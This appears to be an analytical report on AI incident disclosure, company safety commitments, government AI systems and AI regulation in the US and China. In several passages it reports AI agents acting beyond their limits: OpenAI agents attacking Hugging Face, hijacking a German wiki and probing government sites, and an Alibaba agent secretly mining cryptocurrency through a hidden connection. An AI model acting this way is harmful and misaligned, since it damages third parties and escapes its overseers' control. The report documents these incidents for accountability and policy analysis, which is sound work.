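The law probably did not require OpenAI to disclose either incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer, outside a test designed to provoke the deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face attack may have met some of these conditions but doubt it met all of them. A California official told legislators on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". The September incident, which had no known victim, was probably even further from meeting it.

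Outside exposure better explains the first disclosure, because Hugging Face had already gone public. It may have contributed to the second, too. Days before OpenAI's September report, the research firm Transluce said an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI was slower to disclose an incident that no outsider had publicized. Its agents had taken over a German website in May, and the company kept this quiet for weeks while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*.

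Fear of regulators probably mattered as well. By late August Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and other states were asking questions (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which had opposed the bill, asked the state that month to strengthen it. A company in that position has good reason to look candid, and stronger rules would also bind its competitors. Pressure from regulators and the risk of exposure grew together, so one can't tell from the timing which mattered more. Some of the credit may also belong to OpenAI's staff. Philip Torr, an Oxford computer scientist, suggested to Scientific American that other companies might have been less forthcoming.

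OpenAI controlled much of what outsiders learned. It noticed irregular activity in May, but it let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. This resembles American weapons testing before 1983, when the military services judged their own weapons. In November OpenAI let in four outside groups for longer assessments, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*), but it chose the groups and could end the assessments.

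### What American and Chinese companies publish

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, regularly grades leading AI companies on safety. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The American companies Meta and xAI got a D, as did the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. Alibaba, also Chinese, got a D-. The gap between the best and worst American companies was much wider than the gap between the worst American companies and the Chinese ones. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, and the institute has acknowledged that voluntary disclosure is less common in China, where companies answer to regulators. In July 2026 KQED reported that the institute had found many companies quietly retreating from their safety commitments.

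Published commitments are also a poor guide to what a company does. In September 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog, said that OpenAI had released new models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish, including one on loss of control. It said the company might have broken SB 53, California's AI safety law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance, but outsiders have seen little evidence of how the companies carry them out.

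American companies have disclosed far more accidents than Chinese ones. OpenAI has acknowledged dozens since July, and Anthropic and Meta have described their own. The clearest Chinese example comes from a research paper by Alibaba staff. *Unintended subgoals*, a web page on AI governance, quotes their account of an agent that opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's engineers learned of it from firewall alerts and published it voluntarily. As with drone crashes, one country's list may be longer because it reports a larger share of its accidents.

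### Six government AI systems

Governments also use AI systems on their own people. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) directly compared six such systems, tracing each from the first idea to daily use using official documents, audits and investigative reporting. They expected the features that help a government abuse its power to differ between liberal democracies, hybrid regimes and autocracies.

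| System | Place and purpose | Regime label in the study | Public evidence on evaluation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam, welfare fraud | Liberal democracy | Outside evaluators took part | Scrapped |
| Flock Safety cameras | United States, number plates | Liberal democracy | Little | Expanding |
| Facial recognition vans | Britain, policing | Electoral democracy | Outside evaluators took part | Expanding |
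| Lavender | Gaza, military targets | Electoral democracy | Little | Reportedly no longer in use |
| IJOP | Xinjiang, policing | Closed autocracy | Little; pilot results unpublished | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow metro, face payment | Electoral autocracy | Little, beyond pilot results | Expanding |

Weak safeguards, merged databases and rules that users could ignore did not follow regime type. Sania and colleagues found them in democracies as well as autocracies. In Moscow, police used the metro's payment system to detain at least 141 people for protesting. In the United States, officers had to record why they were searching number plates, but gave such vague reasons that audits of the searches were useless.

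The study slightly supports the view that democracies test more carefully. Outside evaluators examined only two of the six systems, both in democracies. Amsterdam's tests showed that SlimmeCheck was more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and the city abandoned it after several audits. But four of the six systems came from democracies, so even if regime type made no difference, both evaluated systems would come from democracies two times in five. The choice of cases adds to the uncertainty, because Sania and colleagues included only systems with enough public information in English and did not study features that might prevent abuse. Lavender, the deadliest of the six, came from a democracy and had little public evaluation.

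### Are liberal democracies retreating from AI safety?

Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, argued that the richest democracies had stopped worrying about AI's dangers. The G7's 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety", although its 2023 code of conduct was mostly about risk. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its institute, and the European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for AI. Congress considered blocking most state AI laws.

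Kraus attributes much, but not all, of this to Donald Trump. In 2022 France proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models. By late 2023 it opposed such rules, after the founding of Mistral, a French AI company whose co-founder Cédric O had been a minister under President Macron. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying also weakened SB 53.

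Kraus conceded that many American states were still passing laws and that waiting could lead to better rules, because nobody knows how AI will develop. His case weakened when California enacted SB 53 seven weeks after he wrote, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. Much of his evidence also concerns the wording of statements, which can change without any change in testing. His case is stronger for the federal government, since Trump was still refusing to restrict AI in September 2026. Even a retreat by democracies would not show that autocracies were more careful, a question Kraus did not address.

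### Visible harm, reputation and rivalry

The reaction to the Hugging Face attack partly fits the accountability argument. Some security experts had expected only a "Three Mile Island for AI" to move policymakers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). The attack injured nobody, yet California reacted within about two months. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill in 2024 requiring yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. In September 2026 he ordered agencies to write new safety plans, reviving parts of that bill (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). The state also set standards for independent audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Congress took 20 months to restrict open-air tests after the sheep deaths at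 Dugway, and members who demanded OpenAI's records after the Hugging Face attack received little.

The quick response depended on the victim being able to speak publicly. Hugging Face had its own engineers, a blog and no reason to protect OpenAI. A Chinese company in the same position could report the attack to regulators but would find it much harder to start a public debate about the law.

Shared reputation, which Ding and Li use to explain China's safe airlines, should matter in AI too, because one company's accident makes people suspicious of the rest. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown. But the airline and nuclear associations work because strong companies can inspect weak ones abroad, and no association appears to inspect AI laboratories in both the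 United States and China. Four American companies founded the AI industry's best-known safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023.

Rivalry discourages caution, though less completely than race models might suggest. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for about 25 days in total while its competitors were still in the market. Trump dismissed calls to slow down, telling reporters the United States was leading China "by a lot", but in the same week he and Xi agreed to share information about AI dangers. RAND had suggested in 2025 that the two countries start with subjects such as incident reporting, because methods that make AI safer can also make it more capable. For now they would have limited official information to exchange, since California's law probably did not cover the Hugging Face attack and the reports required under China's AI rules mostly concern forbidden content.
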